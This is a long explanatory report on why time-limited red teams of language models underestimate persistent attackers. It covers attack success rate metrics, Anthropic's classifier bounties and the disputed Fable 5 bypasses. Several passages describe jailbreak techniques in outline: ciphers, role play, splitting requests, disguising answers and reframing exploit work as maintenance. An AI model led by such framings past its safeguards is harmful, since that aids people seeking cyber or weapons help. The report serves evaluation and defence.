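# The effort gap between time-limited red teams and persistent real-world attackers

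## What does a red team test, and what does attacker effort consist of?

A red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, that attacks a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. Computer-security firms have used red teams for decades, and developers of large language models have adopted the practice. Before a model's release, the developer and outside testers try for a limited time to make it do things it should refuse to do, such as help with a biological weapon or break into a company's network. After release, anyone with an account can try, for as long as they like and with whatever tools have appeared in the meantime. The effort gap is the difference between how much effort testers put in and how much attackers can put in later. Because of this gap, a model can do well in its tests and still fail after release.

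### Safeguards and the ways around them

Safeguards are everything meant to stop misuse of a model, and a well-defended model has several layers of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released that July, describes the company's layers. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It also runs classifiers, separate automated filters that block harmful requests or answers. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then checks those against a written policy. In the larger models, another filter monitors the internal activations while the model writes and can pause the answer partway through. OpenAI also monitors activity across conversations and can restrict or ban an account that repeatedly triggers this monitoring. Each of these layers can miss some misuse. On OpenAI's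 deliberately hard examples, the classifier system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work for one request and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so an attacker who has one can ask nearly anything without finding another. OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make an attacker "spend considerable time and effort" to find them.

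In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the person it works for, usually the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this "indirect" prompt injection. It also uses "prompt injection" for users' attempts to override a developer's instructions, which are closer to jailbreaking. Both prompt injections and jailbreaks can be static, meaning that testers replay a fixed list of prompts, or adaptive, meaning that someone designs or adjusts the attack against a particular defence. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with both a fixed set of hostile prompts and automated attackers that read the model's replies and adjusted their attacks in response.

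### How testers count success

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), and it has two common denominators. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, define it as the share of all attempts that end in a jailbroken response. Other testers report the share of forbidden requests on which an attack succeeds. Once testers may try each request more than once, they need to state the number of tries, which gives ASR@k:

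ASR@k = (forbidden requests on which at least one of k attempts succeeds) ÷ (all forbidden requests tested)

The attack success rate (ASR) per attempt can differ widely from ASR@10, the share of requests that succeed at least once in ten attempts. Suppose a team tries 100 requests ten times each and succeeds in 50 of the 1,000 attempts. Its ASR per attempt is 5%. Its ASR@10 is 50% if the successes fall on 50 different requests, but 5% if they all fall on the same five. Some developers instead report how often the defence holds. OpenAI does this for GPT-6 Astra, and counts the defence as holding against n attempts only if all n fail.

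Many published figures are for a single attempt. The security company Gray Swan publicly records its safety tests on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the headline number for chemical misuse is the chance of a break within one attempt, which is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Readers can't work out the result of a hundred attempts from these numbers without knowing how the successes cluster.

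An attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the attack as much as on the model. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), of the research organisation FAR.AI, put harmful requests to the Chinese open-weight model. It complied with 0.3% of requests when asked directly and up to 99.4% when every request used the same short jailbreak. A tester who had only asked directly would have reported an ASR of 0.3%. Srivastava and colleagues add that an ASR is specific to a session and may not reproduce, and that comparing two applications by ASR is misleading when the testers used different requests.

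### How a pre-release test runs

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists outside testers that include firms and non-profits such as Gray Swan, FAR.AI, SecureBio and METR, along with two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Only some of them attack safeguards. Others measure what a model could do without safeguards, and often want them disabled for the test. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), UK AISI ran the models on a simulated company network with the cyber safeguards disabled, and it warns that the results do not reflect public deployment. A headline about such a test is about the model's capability and is not evidence that its safeguards failed.

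Red teams have little time to test a model. Four private red teams got access to GPT-5.6 on June 3, 2026, and OpenAI published the system card on July 9. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a shorter schedule for a later model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access on October 26 and shared preliminary findings on October 30. It received updated launch candidates on November 6 and had one week to test them before its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. The early findings were still useful. With the biological classifiers switched off, the first variant refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA order screening, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them.

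A red team's result depends as much on which forbidden requests it tests as on how many hours it spends. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a UK AISI researcher described breaking one model in about five hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests, where the developer had focused its work, and in about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A reader who saw only the five-hour figure would greatly overestimate the model's resistance to attack in those other categories.

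A red team also needs a definition of a successful break. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sets a demanding standard, requiring a universal jailbreak to reliably extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. Accuracy matters because some jailbreaks impair the model's abilities while bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also checks for this impairment. Its best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 barely lowered the model's performance on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after further repairs.

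Strict success criteria can also hide weaknesses. The four private teams that tested GPT-6 Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to increase forbidden help while preserving the model's ability. During the same campaign, OpenAI's internal searchers, who had more access, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company then worked on mitigations.

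Time-to-jailbreak is the working time a tester needs to find a jailbreak that meets a stated standard. It is perhaps the most natural unit for the effort gap, but it means little unless reported with the standard and the list of requests tested. Developers may use such results in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They may also keep buying attacks after release through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for weaknesses they report.

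### When one success is enough

Security engineers have long complained that a defender has to stop every attempt while an attacker needs only one to work, and this is true of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI combined two software flaws with a hijacking of the ChatGPT Agent product. The combined attack worked about half the time, and it could let an attacker remotely control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. That success rate is high enough for an attacker who can try the same attack on many people, because one success is enough to take over a victim's account.

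Universal jailbreaks are similar, since one discovery serves for every later question and for everyone the finder shares it with.

By contrast, a person who wants to build a weapon needs many correct answers over weeks, and one bad answer may ruin the work. OpenAI relies on this for GPT-5.6, arguing that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and placing barriers along the whole chain. If a project needs 20 separate answers and a jailbreak works on each independently with probability 0.9, the chance of getting all 20 on the first try is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. With two tries at each question, it rises to about 82%. So the chain protects well only where failure sets the attacker back, either because retries draw attention or because a novice can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. The successes are also no longer independent with a good universal jailbreak, since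 one that works on the first question will probably work on the twentieth.

### What an attacker spends

Attacker effort usually means time, queries, computing power, money and expertise. How much an attacker can achieve with these also depends on their access and on the knowledge that others have already shared.

The components of attacker effort are hard to measure separately. UK AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, and an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second. The expert spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a publicly known weakness, while the second model required a new attack. Part of the fortyfold difference therefore comes from what other people had already published. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts did to develop a similar attack.

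Money is the easiest kind of effort to compare across attackers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of the models could be jailbroken for under $300 each, while the other two resisted. Shared knowledge can reduce the cost to almost nothing. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged, and low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested.

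Access ranges from an ordinary chat window to the full weights of an open model. UK AISI explains that an attacker who has the weights can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate filters, and the developer can't patch a copy it no longer hosts.

| Component | Typical test before release | The world after release |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Days to weeks, with a fixed end | As long as the model is available; no end date for open weights |
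| Queries | Many, often through a special testing interface | Limits for each account, but no fixed total across all users |
| Computing power | Can be very large when the developer runs the search | Modest for most individuals, large for a few groups |
| Money | A set budget for staff and contracts | Anything from a few dollars to a state's budget |
| Expertise | A small number of specialists | Everyone from novices to specialists, working separately or together |
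| Access | Often includes classifier verdicts, policy wording or weakened variants | The ordinary product, or the complete model if its weights are public |
| Shared knowledge | What the team knows on the day of the test | All of that which becomes public, plus whatever people discover later |

### The gap runs both ways

In some rows of the table, red teams have the advantage over the public. When UK AISI tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, model variants with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off account bans. Outsiders get none of this, and OpenAI argues that UK AISI therefore found failures that malicious users would have had much more trouble reaching. By the end of the exchange, developing a universal attack on the full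 system took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of moderation flags, which in ordinary use would probably lead to a ban. Anthropic has also given US and UK government researchers access to its models at different stages of development and to its classifier system, CyberScoop reported.

Developers can also use more computing power than nearly everyone else. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, equivalent to running a single chip for about eighty years. Its lead in human hours is much smaller. The company counted over 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Ten thousand users trying for half an hour each would match that in an evening, although an hour from a curious user is worth far less than an hour from a specialist.

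Privileged access substitutes for time. A tester who can see which classifier blocked a request learns in a minute what an outsider might need days to infer. Nobody has a good estimate of how much time such access saves. In every round of testing reported in the GPT-5.6 card, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests, often within hours, with access to the monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier labels. Without that access, the same work might take days or months, and the published result doesn't show which.

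### What a time limit does to a tester

Penetration testers, who are paid to break into ordinary computer systems, have faced this trade-off for much longer. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve of them about how they choose what to attack. A broad vulnerability assessment typically takes one person two to four days, and a penetration test of a single application takes one or two people five to ten days. A full red-team operation, in which the team secretly pursues a concrete goal inside a company, takes three or four people 30 days or more.

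To save time, clients commonly turn off rate limits and firewalls for the testers, or give them a computer inside the network on the assumption that an attacker would eventually get in. One tester justified starting with administrator rights by saying that "a real attacker can just wait for the next 0-day", meaning the next unknown software flaw. Another said that getting past antivirus software "takes time not skill".

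When clients can't shorten the work this way, testers drop the slow methods. Testers of industrial control systems often have to reverse engineer undocumented communication protocols. Happe and Cito found that they frequently abandon this when time runs short, even though the obscurity of those protocols may be the system's main protection. Only one of the twelve mentioned looking for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks. That person was moving to other work because fuzzing took so much time and machinery. The setup alone takes too long for a job of two to four days. At least one tester also reported losing motivation after three or four days on the same web application.

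The interviewees were all ethical hackers, mostly from Central Europe, and none described work on language models. How much of this carries over is a guess, but a team with two weeks to test a language model seems to have the same incentive to try first what has worked before.

Happe and Cito distinguish these practitioners from security researchers, who may pursue one class of attack for years and publish methods that practitioners then adopt. A model faces both groups after release, but the researchers' patience is harder to fit into a test. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent suggests how much that patience can matter. The team first judged the two software flaws it had found useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. It realized only after further analysis that a prompt injection would get past those protections. If the engagement had ended before then, the report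 might have described both flaws as harmless.

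## What happened when heavily tested safeguards met the public?

Twice since the start of 2025, Anthropic has made safeguards available to the public after testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them. In February 2025 it invited anyone to attack a demonstration of its Constitutional Classifiers, and within a week one team had found a universal jailbreak. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, then took the model offline three days later because of a US government order that followed a reported bypass. Neither episode clearly shows that outsiders found something the testers had missed. In the first, the rules and probably the classifiers had changed between the closed test and the public one. In the second, nobody has shown that the bypass was of the kind the testers were looking for.

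### A closed bounty with no universal jailbreak

Constitutional Classifiers are a pair of filters. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed bug bounty that tested a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bounty ran through HackerOne, a company that connects firms with independent hackers.

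The team invited 405 of 800 applicants, including university professors, experienced red-team contractors and motivated newcomers. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Each participant got ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had to find one method that made the model answer all of them. For grading, the team collected answers from a model without safeguards and listed their key details. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well against that list as the unguarded model did on average. Payment rose with the number of questions a report answered, up to $15,000.

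In two months, participants submitted 113 reports. Nine succeeded on more than six of the ten questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required answers to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the most successful participant reached six across all their reports combined.

The often-quoted "3,000 hours" is the cautious end of an estimate. The team estimated the hours from usage logs, calibrated against participants' survey responses. Their central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and they warn that self-reported hours may make these figures too high.

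One report at first seemed to answer everything. The team traced this to an implementation error that let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer. They didn't count the report because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which component had failed.

The grading was also easier to fool than the filters. Participants behind the best reports mostly reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or drew out very long answers that earned points through their length. So the nine reports that passed on more than six questions probably contained less dangerous help than their scores suggest.

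The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The closed bounty's result therefore applies to a system that was too strict for Anthropic to release as a product without changes.

### The public demonstration

From February 3 to February 10, 2025, anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the new classifiers. The demonstration had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work in an update to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that had announced the method. The company's chart also gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first question, so the participant count may leave out people who tried that question but never passed it.

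Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. It called another winner's method borderline because the participant had to feed in parts of the last answer and change the method substantially for some other questions. The other two passed with several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The successful attacks used ciphers, role play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection, all familiar techniques.

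Anthropic offered no prize money until the third day, when it promised $10,000 to the first person to clear every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid the four winners a total of $55,000. The first complete success came about three days after the offer. The money may have attracted better attackers or kept the existing ones going, or the winners may have needed that long anyway.

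### Why the pair is not an experiment

The public succeeded in a week where selected testers had failed in two months, but it didn't work longer. The demonstration's 3,700 hours fall inside the range that Sharma and colleagues estimated for the closed bounty, and the average participant spent about 11 hours, compared with about 26 in the bounty by the central estimate. The two tests also differed in several other ways.

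| | Closed bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, from 405 invited | 339 counted, open to anyone |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242–7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, across four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons only |
| Pass mark | Half the score of an unguarded model | Enough shared detail with an unguarded model's answer, as judged by Claude |
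| Feedback | For most of the programme, one retry after learning which answers had passed | An automated verdict that participants could request again and again |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Passed every question | Nobody | Four, one with a universal jailbreak |

The classifiers had probably become more lenient too. Sharma and colleagues also describe an improved version, trained on chemical weapons, that raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The demonstration most likely used something close to that version, because it also covered chemical weapons and Anthropic ran it to prepare the method for real products. A filter that lets nearly all harmless traffic through has to let through many borderline requests, and attackers' requests can be among them.

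The choice of questions could matter just as much. In the closed bounty, over 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. When a jailbreak has to work on every question, one hard question can determine whether it succeeds. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether any of the demonstration's eight questions was as hard as the hardest of the original ten.

Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than real misuse in two respects. First, a criminal has no grader and can only check an answer by trying to follow the instructions. Second, the company left the classifiers alone all week, whereas in a real product it could have investigated users who kept setting them off and patched the holes those users found. The second argument seems stronger, because an attacker who already knows some chemistry can judge many answers by reading them, so the grader would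 have saved that person much less work than it saved a novice.

### More hours, and a successor

In a later summary of its first-generation classifiers, Anthropic said that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak. That fits the results of the public demonstration, not those of the closed bounty. The two are easy to confuse because HackerOne helped with both.

A count of one is also too low for the first generation as a whole. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report further bounty testing of their own implementation of the first generation, guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries. Four got answers to all eight questions, and the testers who found those four reported needing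 27 hours on average. By a similar standard, the closed bounty of 2025 would have found some too, because nine of its reports got answers to at least seven of the ten questions at half detail.

The testers could get around the old filters in two main ways. They could scatter a forbidden request across harmless-looking text for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a filter that saw only the answer. Both methods reduced the model's ability. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% correct to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found this spread worrying because it suggests that attackers can find versions that weaken the model less.

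Their remedy was a filter that reads the question and the answer together. They tested it alone, then as the second of two stages to save computing power, and finally behind a monitor of the model's internal activations that requires very little computation.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
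| Joint filter for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Final version, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, with sample questions and grading lists to help them and rewards of up to $35,000. That version refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so this time the bounty tested a system the company could practically deploy. It looks like a real improvement over the first generation, but whether it improves on the two-stage version is much less certain. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, and at the two-stage version's rate of discovery they would have found one or two.

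Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some, but only with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version has withstood about a third as many queries as the bounty sent to the two-stage version. UK AISI has since described a fully automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers.

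The bounty for the two-stage version illustrates the effort gap better than the 2025 pair. Both groups attacked the same system, and the group with more skill and better tools found what the other had missed. The comparison is still imperfect because Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many hours the experts spent.

### What testers found before Fable 5's launch

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which the company described as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities in the world. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, to a small group of vetted defenders. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8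 answers instead.

The company reported several tests at launch. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests, both directly and using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Other outside teams found no universal jailbreak on long tasks in which the model works as an agent. But the company also said that UK AISI had "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window".

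That remark is better evidence of the effort gap than the 1,000 hours are. A skilled team was already making progress in its first short attempt, so the absence of a universal jailbreak meant only that no one had found one by launch day. Anthropic wrote at launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. To help detect them, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

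Some of the launch results were easier to read too much into. Anthropic published a chart showing that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, with a note that nobody had tried to evade the safeguards in those runs.

### The first public claims

Within about two days, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he described using several cooperating AI agents to write the prompts. He posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives.

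Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the safety systems. It said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the rest contained general, publicly available information. It also distinguished the model's own refusals, which people have long been able to talk models out of, from the separate classifiers, which it said were still working. A wider review of recent usage found no successful attempt to get truly dangerous material.

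Outside opinion was divided. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks "within days" but did not elaborate. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports tests by Hall's employer, 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI systems that runs every jailbreak it knows of against each new model. Eleven worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall considers 11 a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short.

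0DIN sells a scanner for this kind of testing, so it has some interest in the number being above zero. But it credits Anthropic with the fall from 130, and an attacker could have used any of the 11 without inventing anything. Hall doesn't list the subjects the 11 covered, so we can't tell whether they got past the classifiers or only past the model's own refusals. Anthropic's answer to Pliny depends on this distinction.

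### The Amazon report and the order of June 12

The bypass that Anthropic blames for the government's order came from researchers at Amazon, who prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. According to the security specialist Kate Moussouris, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they openly asked for a security review but went ahead when they presented the job as ordinary maintenance. In several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs.

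Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening. It said that the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and its own staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same simple flaws without any bypass. It argued that if such a finding were generally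 treated as grounds for a recall, nearly all new releases by every leading developer would stop.

Much of the government's side comes second-hand. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The letter cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no specifics. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Commerce directive* relays a report by the news site Axios that officials were worried about a jailbreak said to bypass the classifiers for cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

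That sounds more like Pliny's claim than Amazon's finding, and Hall also names Pliny's post as the cause of the order. But in its later account, Anthropic names only the Amazon report. Officials may have had both in mind.

Officials had some reason for caution either way. The developer had said that the underlying model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than nearly any human expert, and that the safeguards made general release acceptable. An official who then heard from a major technology company that the safeguards had a flaw couldn't easily know how serious it was. Hurt feelings may also have played a part. In a press report that Willison quotes, a source close to the administration's thinking suggested that if perfect resistance was impossible, the answer might be "an attitude fix", so that nobody felt dismissed.

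### Back online with a new classifier

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

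Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account. The company had repeated Amazon's work with other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier with the government's help, and reported that it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine programming. Tom's Hardware also reported that CAISI had reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of a favourable verdict from the government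 that had just shut down its product, and a statement from CAISI itself would be stronger evidence.

The 99% figure also needs to be read with care, because it measures how well the classifier stops a technique its makers knew about when they trained it, not how well it would stop an adaptive attack.

### Did the bypasses refute the test?

Anthropic's case depends on its classifiers' safety margin, the many probably harmless requests that they deliberately block along with plainly harmful ones. The company distinguishes universal jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a single dangerous behaviour, and from minor ones, which only get requests in the safety margin past the classifiers. It classes every bypass of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor. On that view, nothing that happened in June contradicts the testers, who had looked for universal jailbreaks and reported finding none.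 Anthropic has since published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

The comparison with other models supports this, and so does Moussouris, who doesn't work for Anthropic and considered the work ordinary defence. If a small model from the previous year can write the same demonstration, Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that a criminal couldn't have got elsewhere.

Yet the comparison covers only what Amazon asked the model to do. The researchers chose known and planted flaws, which is a sensible way to test a bypass because they could check the answers, but weaker models can also find flaws like these. Anthropic's statement that the technique exposed no unique capability is true of the demonstration. None of the published results shows whether the technique would have unlocked the model's unusual abilities on a harder target. Testing that would require code with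 a flaw that only a model of this class can find.

Schneier's blunter reading also has some merit. Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked for a security review, but went ahead when they described much the same work differently. Anyone who took "safeguards" to mean that the model won't do what it refuses to do would see that as a failure, however modest the result. Anthropic had warned of such failures at launch, so it hadn't misled anyone, but a customer or an official could easily hear "thousands of hours" and "no universal jailbreak" and expect more than Anthropic had claimed.

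The bypasses are therefore consistent with what the testers found, but they count against a broader claim that the tests never supported. The public had also had very little time to look for a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had discovered one, Fable 5 had been available for about three days, and people outside the company had been unable to attack it for the two and a half weeks since.

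### After July

In July 2026, someone claimed to have a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 but withheld the method. No one appears to have publicly confirmed or refuted the claim. It is hard to assess without the method, because the finder may be acting responsibly or may have something much narrower than a universal jailbreak.

The closest thing to an answer is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1. In the card, dated September 1, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for that model. This doesn't settle the July claim, because the model is different and "critical" is a grade on Anthropic's own scale that doesn't mean universal. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports automated attacks on both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

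According to the same card, Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to do. Only writing the exploit goes beyond what the new model allows. In less than three months, an activity that had helped trigger a worldwide shutdown became a permitted use of a more capable model. That fits Anthropic's view that the Amazon bypass had been minor. It also means that what counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer prohibits at the time, so jailbreak counts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 don't measure the same thing.

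Claude Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as open to all users, again with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. With releases two or three months apart, testers have little time with each model, and how much of their earlier work still applies depends on what the developer has changed. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biological safeguards, so earlier testing of those still had some value. Its cyber safeguards were partly new, and the model could do more damage if they failed.

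## How does attack success grow with the number of attempts?

Bounty hunters sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Anthropic's classifiers, and one more query usually costs an attacker very little. A pre-release test covers only the start of a long series of attempts, so it matters how fast success grows after that. On most systems researchers have measured, success grows quickly at first and then slowly for a very long time. With each tenfold increase in attempts, attackers succeed on some requests that had failed until then.

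### One formula and three requests

Suppose that a single attempt at forbidden request i succeeds with probability p_i, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p_i)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. Averaging over the requests gives the expected attack success rate at k attempts:

ASR@k = average over all requests of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

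Take a test with only three requests, whose values of p are 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001.

| Attempts per request | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.00001 | ASR@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 3% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 10% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 10% | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The success rate at 100 attempts is 37%. Applying the formula directly to the one-attempt score of about 3%, as if all the requests were equally hard, gives 97%. This estimate is too high because nearly all of the one-attempt score comes from the easiest request, which counts as only one success however many attempts are made. A one-attempt score is therefore of little use for predicting the rest of the curve unless one also knows how widely the requests differ in difficulty.

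As a rule of thumb, k attempts will succeed on most requests whose per-attempt success probability p is well above 1/k, and on few whose p is well below it. For example, a red team that tries each request 100 times will usually fail on one that works once in 5,000 attempts, but an attacker who tries it 10,000 times will probably succeed.

The formula also needs the attempts to differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that they can differ only if there is randomness in how the attack words the request, or in the model or its defence. Sending the same text 100 times to a system that always gives the same reply amounts to one attempt. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. This check catches exact repetition but not much else, since 100 differently worded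 refusals would also pass.

Real attackers also learn from their attempts. If someone finds a universal jailbreak while working on one request, p jumps for all the other requests too. The formula leaves out this learning and models an attacker who only keeps trying, which is close to the weakest form of persistent attack.

### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of blind persistence on the leading models of the time. Their program makes random surface changes to a forbidden request, sends it to the model and has another model grade the answer. It repeats this until the grader flags an answer as harmful or the program reaches N attempts. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with a limit of 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and sound. People then reviewed every answer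 the grader flagged. The bar for success was fairly low, because any information relevant to the request counted, even if it was incomplete.

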